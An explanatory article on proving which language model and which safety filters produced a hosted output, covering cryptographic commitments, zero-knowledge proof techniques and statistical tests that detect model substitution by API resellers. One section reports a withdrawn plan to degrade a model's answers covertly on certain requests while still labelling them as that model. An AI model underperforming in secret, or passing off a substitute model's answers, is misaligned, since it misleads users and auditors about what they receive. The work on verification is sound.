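# Proving which AI model and which safety filters produced an output without revealing the weights

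## What would a provider have to prove, and why can outsiders not check it now?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Most people use the strongest models through a hosted service. They send a question to a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which runs inference on its own machines and returns the answer. The company keeps the weights secret because they are a commercial asset and because anyone with a copy could run the model without the company's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful outputs.

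Because providers keep their weights secret, users, auditors and regulators usually cannot confirm which model answered a request or which checks the answer passed. Two techniques could let them do so without revealing the weights: zero-knowledge proofs, which rest on mathematics, and hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about the code loaded on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. It also quotes a public commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype of "provable inference", which would tie each output to a specific set of weights.

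### The path of one request

When someone types a question about a virus into a chat window, the provider's software combines it with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The software may also add earlier messages, files or search results. An input filter, usually a smaller AI model, checks this material. If the filter flags nothing, the combined text goes to the main model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

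The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step randomly draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often this step picks a token other than the most likely one. The system adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. An output filter checks the answer as it grows and can cut it off, so the user sees only what is left.

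Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives a real example. Classifiers (programs that sort content into allowed and disallowed) run on every request to the company's Fable models and check everything the model reads, including web pages and files that the user never typed. If a virology question triggers a classifier, the software re-runs the request on a less capable model, Opus 5, and labels the answer to show the switch. Requests for help with attack software go to the older Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. Customers who connect their own software through the API (programming interface) have to configure the fallback themselves. A customer who pays for one model may therefore legitimately receive an answer from another, and the provider's own label is the only sign of the switch.

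### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are trained into a model's weights. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. The model computes these refusals the same way it computes any other answer, without a separate program, so evidence about which weights ran is also evidence about any safeguards trained into them.

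A provider can rewrite the instructions in the system prompt in minutes without changing the weights or the model's name.

Classifiers that run beside the model are safety filters in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules about permitted and forbidden content, generate training data from the rules, and train a small model on that data to serve as the classifier. OpenAI used classifiers to route suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks.

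A probe is also a small classifier, but its input is the main model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. It can detect patterns that don't appear in the text, so an outsider who sees only the text has little chance of knowing whether a probe exists.

Some safeguards apply to accounts and depend on activity across many requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold can lose access to the most cyber-capable models during a review. If the customer has given each end user an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" for Opus 5, so the same words from two accounts may be treated differently.

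An episode from June 2026 shows how much of this a provider can change without users seeing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, originally included special limits on requests about building frontier AI models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Instead of using a fallback, the company would have made the model less effective by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the internal activity in a chosen direction) or applying light fine-tuning. The answers would still have been labelled Fable 5.

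*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible, with a labelled fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ship sooner. That is a real engineering reason, but the public could object only because Anthropic had published the policy.

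### Why the answer's text is weak evidence

A model is hard to recognise by its writing because its tokens are drawn at random. Many models give some probability to the same sentence, so a single answer rules out few of them. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a provider can claim to have drawn any token whose probability was above zero.

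Statistical evidence therefore has to come from many answers, and a provider can dilute it. Write P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x) for the probability that the promised model gives answer y to input x, and P<sub>alt</sub>(y|x) for a cheaper substitute. A provider that uses the promised model for a fraction p of requests produces answers from the mixture

p · P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x) + (1 − p) · P<sub>alt</sub>(y|x),

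which moves closer to the honest distribution as p approaches 1.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main ways of catching such a provider. They used models with public weights, so they knew the right answer. Their hardest case was quantization, where the provider stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing time.

They first trained text classifiers to tell four models from their quantized copies, with 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between different models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of one series, so the method fails specifically on near-copies. Asking the models to identify themselves also failed. In 500 identity queries per model, the answers gave at most a family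 name and a developer, and direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A system prompt with a false identity also misled the models often enough to make the method unreliable.

Cai and colleagues also ran a model equality test, which compares two batches of completions and estimates how likely it is that one distribution produced both. The test's power is the share of real substitutions it detects. For the smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the quantized copy. Power was higher for larger models, but it fell to about 0.05, the test's false alarm rate, when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy.

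Benchmark exams were no better at telling the versions apart. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. A dishonest provider could also recognise exam questions and send them to the genuine model. Even when the most likely token was chosen every time to remove randomness, no commercial service's output over 100 queries exactly matched a local run of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

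Log probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it produced, gave the strongest signal. An auditor can use them only if the provider releases them and the auditor has a reference copy of the model to compare against. Anthropic's API did not provide log probabilities in March 2025.

Later tests detect substitutes better, at least those that differ more from the original. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern works as a fingerprint. Five such questions and 250 requests, at an estimated cost of under five cents, gave high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. But the method needs a trusted endpoint to supply the reference fingerprint, and a changed system prompt or setting can cause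 a false alarm.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each answer by how surprising the claimed model would find it. If s<sub>t</sub> is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), H<sub>t</sub> its expected value and σ<sub>t</sub>² its variance, the score for a whole answer is

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √Σσ<sub>t</sub>².

The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which corrects for most honest differences in settings, and then counts the answers with z above 3. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test had power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. These results are not directly comparable with the equality test's failure at 20%, because *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit floating-point weights as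 an honest way to serve a model, while Cai and colleagues treated undisclosed quantization as the fraud to catch. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the newer test caught nothing at 10% substitution and only 7% of cases at 25%. The auditor must also hold the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models.

Some resellers do seem to substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found them used in 187 academic papers. It examined three services in depth, with eight models on each, and 11 of these 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test. Some answers sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4, a small open model. The test was right 96% of the time on controlled endpoints, where the researchers knew which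 model was running, so a few of the 11 failures could be errors, but hardly all of them.

Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. Either the fingerprint test was wrong or something else between the user and the model had changed, and the measurements are not enough to tell which.

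*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut official prices gave answers measurably different from those of the official service, as did two of the ten that did not. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden prompt or from inflated counts, and the customer cannot tell which.

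None of this shows that a major developer has secretly swapped models on its own service. The three reseller studies use the developer's official service as their reference. Outsiders testing a closed model on its developer's own machines have no second official service to compare it with, and they don't have the weights. Repeated tests might show that the service changed between March and April, but not which version, if either, was the promised one. Text reveals even less about filters, because a harmless answer that passed a filter is identical to one that no filter checked.

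### Commitments and proofs

A provider that wanted to offer better evidence would first have to pin down what it is talking about. A commitment does this: it is a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The simplest example uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and finding two files with the same string is beyond any practical amount of computing. If W stands for the weights and k for a secret random number, the provider publishes

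c = H(W, k).

The provider cannot later pass off other weights as W, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The same method works for any digital object. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) hash a user's input together with the response in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, so that later changes to either can be detected.

A commitment doesn't show which model produced an answer, since the provider could publish c and run a different model. The provider also needs a proof that connects the answer to the commitment. The provider is the prover, and the verifier who checks the proof may be a user, an auditor or a regulator. The provider would have to prove roughly that there are weights W and a number k such that H(W, k) = c, and that running W on input x gives output y. The statement also has to fix the random draw of tokens,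 or the provider would keep the freedom that Pal and colleagues describe.

Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds. If the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.

Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. In practice, this guarantee usually assumes that the prover has limited computing power.

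Zero knowledge means the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about W. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone who does not know W could produce a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees, because then the real proof cannot leak anything else about W.

### Four claims

"The right model answered, with its safeguards on" sounds like one assertion. It contains at least four, and they need different evidence.

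1. The committed model produced this output.
2. The committed filter ran on this input and output.
3. The committed versions are the ones that were examined.
4. They are adequate.

Claim 1 is the statement about W above, but the input x has to include the hidden system prompt and anything else the provider added. Otherwise a provider could truthfully prove that the right weights ran even if its instructions had made the answer worse.

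Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1, because a filter is a separate program with its own weights. Jin and colleagues begin with a developer who advertises a filter and then skips it or misconfigures it. Even a flawless proof about the main model would not reveal this to the developer's users.

Claim 3 links the service to an earlier evaluation. A customer may want to know whether an evaluator's results from several months ago still apply, and the model's name is not enough to tell them. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but kept the model's name. The change was public and meant to help users, but anyone who had tested the June filter now had results for a filter no longer in use. If the evaluator had recorded a commitment to the filter at the time of testing, a customer could compare it with the commitment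 in use today.

Comparing hashes can't settle claim 4, because a filter can run exactly as promised and still miss a lot of unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety filter, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test by Jin and colleagues, who warn developers against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. Whether 54% is good enough depends on what gets through, who might use it, and what the rest of the system would catch.

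## How does a zero-knowledge proof of inference work?

A proof of inference connects four public things with two secret ones. The public things are the input x, the output y, the commitment c and the architecture f, which is the fixed sequence of operations a model performs and leaves only the weights open. The secrets are the weights W and the commitment's random number k. The provider has to show that it knows a W and a k for which

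Com(W, k) = c and f(W, x) = y.

In *zkGPT*, a proof system for the small 2019 language model GPT-2, Qu, Sun and colleagues call the secret part the witness, which is the standard term.

The proof must show that the provider knows W and k, because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would be worthless. A hash is so short that a great many files share each value, even though nobody can find two that do. There is therefore very probably a file that matches c and also produces whatever answer a dishonest provider wants to give. To establish knowledge, cryptographers require that it be possible in principle to extract W and k from any successful prover by running its program repeatedly with different random challenges. Since the provider can't find a second file that matches c, the extracted weights must be the ones it committed to.

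The verifier also needs to know f. Closed providers often keep architectural details private too, but to use the published systems they would have to disclose at least the shape of the computation.

### Committing to the weights

An ordinary SHA-256 hash is enough to fix the weights, but it is awkward to use inside a proof. Each proof would have to show that the hash of billions of weights equals c, and hash functions scramble bits in ways that take many equations to express. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), one use of SHA-256 inside a proof takes about 25,000 equations.

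Designers therefore use commitments that the prover can open in part. One is a Merkle tree, which hashes blocks of data in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the prover reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree with a million blocks needs only 20 hashes. Another is a polynomial commitment, in which the prover treats the weights as values of a polynomial. The prover can later give the polynomial's value at any point the verifier names, with a short proof that the value is right.

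In FlashProve, the research prototype that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, the provider commits to a model once and then proves each response separately. One commitment covers about 16 million requests, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so a busy service would soon need another. A new commitment with a new random number looks unrelated to the old one even if the weights are the same, so the provider would probably have to give its customers an extra proof that the model had not changed.

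### From decimals to a finite field

A proof needs exact arithmetic in which polynomials follow the usual rules of algebra, and a finite field provides this. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and every result wraps around at p. If p is 17, then 9 + 12 = 4. Fields used in practice are far larger, so that the sums inside a model never wrap around by accident.

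Weights are decimals, so the prover has to scale and round them first. Suppose it stores every number in units of 1/256. The weight 0.7312 becomes 187, and an intermediate value of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product is 59,840 in units of 1/65,536, so the prover divides by 256 and rounds to get 234. This represents 0.9141, close to the exact answer of 0.9140. Qu and colleagues use a general form of this rule, in which each layer has its own scale.

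The prover now runs the whole model in this arithmetic and keeps all the intermediate numbers. Each operation becomes an equation, called a constraint, that those numbers must satisfy. For example, a constraint might require one number to be the sum or product of two others. The claim is true if every constraint holds, the weights match c, and the first and last numbers match x and y. The prover must then convince a verifier of this without showing it the numbers, and checking the proof must take the verifier far less work than running the model.

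### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 69 billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a claimed result with far less computation.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product AB is the matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and multiplies it through both sides:

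Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the prover had claimed 23 instead of 22, the first entry of Cr would have been 19 + 46 = 65, and the verifier would have rejected the claim. For the larger matrices, the check takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 50 million small multiplications instead of 69 billion.

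A false claim can pass the check if the verifier happens to pick a bad r. With r = (1, 0), the wrong entry would have been multiplied by zero and the error missed. If the claim is false, some row of D = AB − C contains a nonzero entry d<sub>j</sub>, and the check passes only if that row times r is zero. For any fixed values of the other entries of r, exactly one of the p possible values of r<sub>j</sub> makes this product zero. So a false claim passes with probability at most 1/p, which is roughly 3 in 10<sup>39</sup> in a field with about 2<sup>128</sup> elements.

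The prover must commit to its claim before the verifier draws the random numbers. A prover that knew r = (1, 2) in advance could replace the first row of C with (21, 21) and still pass the check, since 21 + 42 is also 63. The same rule applies to every later step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025; NanoZK is by Zhaohui Wang) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of the open model DeepSeek-V3. It replaces the random vector with a single random number z and adds up all the entries of the product, weighted by powers of z. With z = 2, the entries of C give 19 + 2 × 22 + 4 × 43 + 8 × 50 = 635. The prover can compute the same number from A and B without forming their product. It combines the first column of A into 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 and the first row of B into 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. The second column and row give 18 and 23, and 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 = 635. This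 is Freivalds' check with r = (1, z), followed by one more compression. A wrong C passes only if z is a root of a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, so the chance is at most 3/p.

### Sumcheck

Freivalds' verifier still has to read A, B and C, which exposes the weights when B holds secret ones and is slow when there are hundreds of matrices. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by letting a prover convince a verifier of the value of a long sum while the verifier looks up the terms at only one random point.

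The first step is to turn each matrix into a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The formula

Ã(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k

gives exactly the entries of A when u is the row and k the column, but it also has a value at (2, 4) or any other pair of field elements. This formula is the matrix's multilinear extension: it agrees with the table at zeros and ones, and no variable has a power above 1. For the other two matrices, the extensions are B̃(k, v) = 5 + 2k + v and C̃(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv.

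If C = AB, then C̃(u, v) equals the sum of Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v) over k = 0 and k = 1, for every u and v. The verifier picks u = 2 and v = 3 at random. The claimed product gives C̃(2, 3) = 100. To show that the sum is also 100, the prover sends the polynomial

g(k) = Ã(2, k) · B̃(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. A dishonest prover could have sent some other polynomial with the right total, so the verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. It then needs only two more numbers, Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16, and checks that their product is also 144.

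With the false entry 23, C̃(2, 3) would have been 97. The prover would then have needed a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 97, which the true polynomial doesn't satisfy. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so a check at a random k would miss the false entry with probability at most 2/p.

For matrices of size 4,096, a row or column number has 12 binary digits, and the sum over k has 4,096 terms. The prover and verifier repeat the step above 12 times, once for each digit of k. In each round, the prover sends three numbers and the verifier replies with one random number. At the end, the verifier again needs only one value of Ã and one of B̃. The total chance of error, including from the random choice of u and v, is at most 48/p.

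B̃ belongs to the weights, so the prover supplies its value by opening the polynomial commitment at that point. In a real model, A is the output of the previous layer, so the value of Ã becomes a new claim about that layer, which another sumcheck reduces to a claim about that layer's own input. This repeats until the claims are about the model's input, which the verifier already has. The GKR protocol (after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) organises a whole computation this way. In its original form, the weights would have to pass through every layer before the one that uses them, so Qu and colleagues adopt a variant in which any layer can read them directly. A large model needs many such runs, and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, counts about 2,000 of them in a single FlashProve proof.

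### Hiding what the checks reveal

Sumcheck saves the verifier work, but on its own it leaks information. The equation B̃(4, 3) = 16 is linear in the four entries of B, so a verifier with four such values at suitable points could solve for the whole matrix. The coefficients of g also leak information.

Two additions keep the sumcheck from revealing the weights. First, the prover masks its messages. It commits to a random polynomial before the sumcheck, then runs the sumcheck on the true polynomial plus a random multiple of this mask. The verifier can correct for the mask's total, but each message it sees looks like random numbers. Second, the prover keeps the final values hidden inside commitments and proves that the committed values multiply to the right result.

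Hashes of secret data need similar care. NanoZK publishes hashes linked to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. Someone who could list all the likely activations could hash each one and look for a match. Wang shows that the hashes reveal nothing as long as the activations are hard to guess, which depends on the prompts being hard to guess.

The provider still has to read the prompt to answer it, but can hide it from an auditor. In NanoZK, the input can be part of the witness, so a third party sees a commitment to the conversation and can still check which model handled it.

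### Softmax and other non-linear steps

Finite fields support addition and multiplication. A language model also uses exponentials, square roots and divisions, which an ordinary field equation can't express directly.

Division in a finite field can give a different answer from the rounded one the model needs. In the field with 17 elements, 7 divided by 2 is 12, because 2 × 12 = 24 and 24 wraps around to 7, but the model needs the rounded answer, 3. Qu and colleagues let the prover supply the result as "advice" and then prove that it is right. For 7 divided by 2, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 1, then proves that 7 = 2 × 3 + 1, that the remainder is less than 2, and that the quotient is small enough that multiplying it by 2 doesn't wrap around. Without the limit on the quotient, a prover could pass off 12 with remainder 0 as the answer.

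Square roots work the same way. Normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in each layer at a steady size, divides by the root of their average square. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7, the squares add up to 119, which is 4 × 29 + 3, so the average rounds down to 29. Wang's ZK-DeepSeek adds 1 for stability and requires a whole number r with r² ≤ 30 < (r + 1)², so r must be 5. The true root is nearer 5.5, which is why real systems scale their numbers up before rounding.

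Limits such as "less than 2" need a separate proof, because a field has no natural order. Provers usually use a lookup argument, which shows that every number in a secret list appears in a public table. To prove that a number lies between 0 and 255, the prover shows that it appears in a table of those 256 values. For larger ranges, Qu and colleagues use Lasso, which splits a large table into several small ones.

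Tables can also hold the values of a function. NanoZK has a table of 65,536 input-output pairs for each function it needs. For exponentials, the inputs run from −8 to 8. The prover shows that each pair it used is in the table, which takes one constraint per lookup. The outputs are slightly off because the inputs are rounded to the nearest entry. For GELU, a smooth function that damps negative numbers, the average relative error is 0.026%.

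How does the prover show that secret numbers appear in a table without revealing which ones? Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, use an identity between sums of fractions. Suppose the table is (1, 2, 3) and the secret list is (2, 2, 3). The prover counts how often it used each entry, which gives 0, 2 and 1. Then

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3) = 0/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3)

for every X. If the list contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(X + 5), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal everywhere. The prover commits to the list and the counts, the verifier picks a random X, and a sumcheck confirms the two totals. To look up pairs instead of single numbers, the prover first merges each pair into one number with another random coefficient.

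Softmax is harder to prove. It turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the model uses it in every layer to decide how much weight to give each token when processing another. Each output depends on the whole row, so a lookup table would need an entry for every possible row. Sun and colleagues avoid this with a three-step method. In the first step, the prover shifts all the scores in a row by a constant, chosen so that their exponentials add up to 1. This shift doesn't change the softmax outputs, so each output is now the exponential of a single number.

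The prover then splits the exponent into digits. If the exponent is −37 in some small unit, then exp(−37) = exp(−7) · exp(−30), so two tables of ten entries can replace one table of a hundred. With three digits in base 256, 768 entries replace about 16.8 million. The verifier then checks that each row of outputs adds up to 1, allowing for rounding. Only the right constant gives that total, so the verifier doesn't need to check the complicated calculation that produced the constant.

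Each check is simple, but together they take a lot of computation because a rounding step follows nearly every multiplication, and each rounding step needs a range proof. Qu and colleagues found that range proofs were the bottleneck in their system, so they merged neighbouring rounding steps to reduce the number of proofs.

### Linking the layers

GKR treats the model as one long computation. NanoZK splits the model into layers and proves each one separately, which limits the memory the prover needs and lets different machines prove different layers at the same time.

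Here, h<sub>0</sub> denotes the input after its conversion to numbers, and h<sub>ℓ</sub> denotes the activations after layer ℓ. The proof for layer ℓ shows that h<sub>ℓ</sub> follows from h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> with that layer's weights, and that those weights belong to the published commitment. A provider could still prove each layer honestly but feed one of them activations from somewhere else. To prevent this, every boundary between layers gets its own commitment, and the proofs on both sides must refer to it.

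The formal version works as follows. The prover makes an algebraic commitment B<sub>ℓ</sub> to the activations h<sub>ℓ</sub>, and computes

c<sub>ℓ</sub> = H(c<sub>ℓ−1</sub>, B<sub>ℓ</sub>, ℓ).

Each value in this chain depends on all the earlier ones. The layer proof shows that the secret activations open B<sub>ℓ</sub>. The hashing happens outside the proof, where anyone can repeat it with little computation. The verifier accepts if every layer proof is valid, each layer's output commitment equals the next layer's input commitment, and the end of the chain matches y.

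If a provider gets a false output past these checks, its computation must first depart from the true one at some layer. Then either the verifier accepted a proof of a false statement for that layer, or two different sets of activations fit the same commitment. Wang adds up the chances of both over a model with 32 layers and gets at most 3 in 10<sup>37</sup>, assuming the verifier checks every layer. This bound is theoretical, and Wang has measured the design only on small pieces, including complete layers up to a width of 128, compared with 768 in the smallest GPT-2.

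A chain of separate proofs grows with the number of layers. Wang's ZK-DeepSeek avoids this with recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can prove that it checked two proofs and found both valid. The prover merges its proofs in pairs, then merges the results, until a single short proof covers the whole model. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the model by type of operation and uses a reusable proof method for each type, so the same methods can serve different architectures.

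### Fixing the choice of tokens

The proof described so far covers one pass through the model, which produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. NanoZK stops there, with the scores as its output y. A user receives tokens, so a complete proof must also cover how each token is chosen from the scores and the many passes that a long answer takes.

The prover can start after the model has finished its answer. All the tokens are then known, and the scores at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so one pass over the prompt and answer together gives the scores at every position. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) certifies the finished sequence in this way. Encoding the step-by-step generation would have required either a set of equations that grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally heavy model of computer memory. FlashProve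 also proves outputs after they are generated, in batches.

The prover then has to show that each token follows from the scores. At temperature zero, the model picks the token with the highest score, and a range proof for each other token shows that its score isn't higher. With random sampling, the prover uses a number between 0 and 1 to pick each token. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a draw of 0.62 selects the second, because it falls between 0.5 and 0.8. The proof shows that the draw falls in the chosen token's interval.

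This is only useful if the provider can't choose the random draws. Otherwise it could try many seeds and keep the answer it liked best, a loophole that Pal and colleagues identified. One remedy is for the provider to commit to a secret number before it sees the request, and for the user to send another number with the request. The hash of the two numbers is the seed that determines all the draws, so neither side can control them alone. The seed becomes part of the statement that the provider proves.

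### Removing the conversation

Every check above depends on a verifier who sends random numbers at the right moment. That is impractical for a service with millions of users. The resulting evidence also convinces only the verifier who took part, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides agreed on the random numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. Whenever the protocol requires a challenge, the prover hashes the commitment, the input, the output and all the messages it has sent so far, then uses the hash as the challenge. The verifier later recomputes the hash.

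The false first row of (21, 21) from the earlier example passes the check for r = (1, 2). But r is now the hash of the claim, so when the prover changes the row, r changes too, and the false row almost certainly fails. The prover can keep trying other false matrices without the verifier seeing the failed attempts. In a field of 101 elements, it would succeed after about a hundred attempts. Non-interactive proofs therefore need tiny error rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, even 2<sup>80</sup> attempts have only about a 4 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of success.

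The hash also has to include every public value. If it left out the output y, a prover could learn the challenges first and then look for a false output that fits them.

The resulting proof is a file that anyone can download and check offline. If it is also short and quick to check, cryptographers call it a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). Qu and colleagues report a proof of 101 kilobytes for GPT-2. They note that some earlier interactive systems had to exchange gigabytes of data and couldn't be converted into this non-interactive form.

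### Hashes or elliptic curves

The commitments underneath a proof system largely determine how big its proofs are and what could break them. Two families dominate.

An elliptic curve supplies a large set of points that one can add together. To commit to the weights w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on, the prover publishes the point

w<sub>1</sub>G<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>G<sub>2</sub> + … + kH,

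where the Gs and H are fixed public points and k is random. The commitment is safe only while nobody knows how the public points are related. If someone found a number s such that G<sub>2</sub> = sG<sub>1</sub>, then the weights (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>) and (w<sub>1</sub> + s, w<sub>2</sub> − 1) would give the same point, and a provider could switch between them. Finding s is the discrete logarithm problem. No known method solves it on ordinary computers for well-chosen curves, but a sufficiently large quantum computer would.

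In return, the proofs are very small. NanoZK uses a technique that repeatedly folds a long list of numbers in half, so the proof grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Each layer has two parts, attention and a simpler network, and each part needs a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes. Wang gives a total of about 83 kilobytes for 12 layers. The technique also needs no trusted setup, a preparatory step in some other curve-based systems that generates secret values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.

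In hash-based systems, the prover first encodes its data with an error-correcting code, so that changing even one weight alters a large share of the encoded values. It then builds a Merkle tree from these values and publishes the root, and the verifier asks to see values at random positions. If a false claim alters half of the values, 128 random checks miss it with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>. These systems assume only that the hash function is sound, and no known quantum attack breaks a good hash function outright.

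FlashProve belongs to this family, and 杨 identifies its hash function as BLAKE2. Razzaq reports that its proofs take 18.78 megabytes. They are this large because each position the verifier inspects comes with its own path of hashes. NanoZK's proofs total 83 kilobytes, less than 1/200 of that size, but the comparison is rough because FlashProve's figure is for a model with 400 billion weights and NanoZK's is for one the size of GPT-2.

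A future quantum computer is hardly a concern for a chat message that someone checks the same day, but it matters more for records. An auditor who keeps curve-based proofs for fifteen years would need independent evidence of when each one was made, since by then someone might be able to forge them. The weights would be in less danger, because the random term kH in a commitment of this form hides them completely, whatever computer the attacker has.

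### The proved model and the served model

Most of these systems prove an integer version of the model, a copy that computes with rounded whole numbers. Providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, where each number has a fixed count of significant digits and a movable point. Graphics processors are built for floating-point arithmetic, but it is hard to prove because a proof would have to reproduce every rounding. The hardware rounds after each operation in a way that depends on the size of the result, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when the computer adds first and 1 when it subtracts first. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier floating-point design that needed thousands of constraints to prove a division or an exponential.

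The integer version is usually close to the original. Wang measured how much NanoZK's tables change perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and found a difference below 0.0001. Errors built up slowly across the layers of a 12-layer test model, and the typical error with all 12 layers approximated was less than three times the error with only one approximated. Gailly and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy, but Yang and colleagues list lost precision among the main difficulties of proving real-valued computations in finite fields.

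Averages of this kind show that the integer version is about as good as the served model, but an honest provider needs it to choose exactly the same tokens. If the served model gives its two best tokens scores of 14.2031 and 14.2030, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. If this happened at one token in a thousand, about 63% of thousand-token answers would contain at least one mismatch.

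The provider cannot produce a valid proof for such an answer, even if the reason is innocent, because the statement "the integer version produced this text" is false and soundness prevents anyone from proving a false statement. A user would see a failed proof and couldn't tell whether a rounding difference or a swapped model caused it.

A served model can also give different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this happens even at temperature zero, both in commercial services and when people run open models on their own hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different graphics processors. A provider therefore has to specify the exact computation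 that defines the output before it can prove anything about that output.

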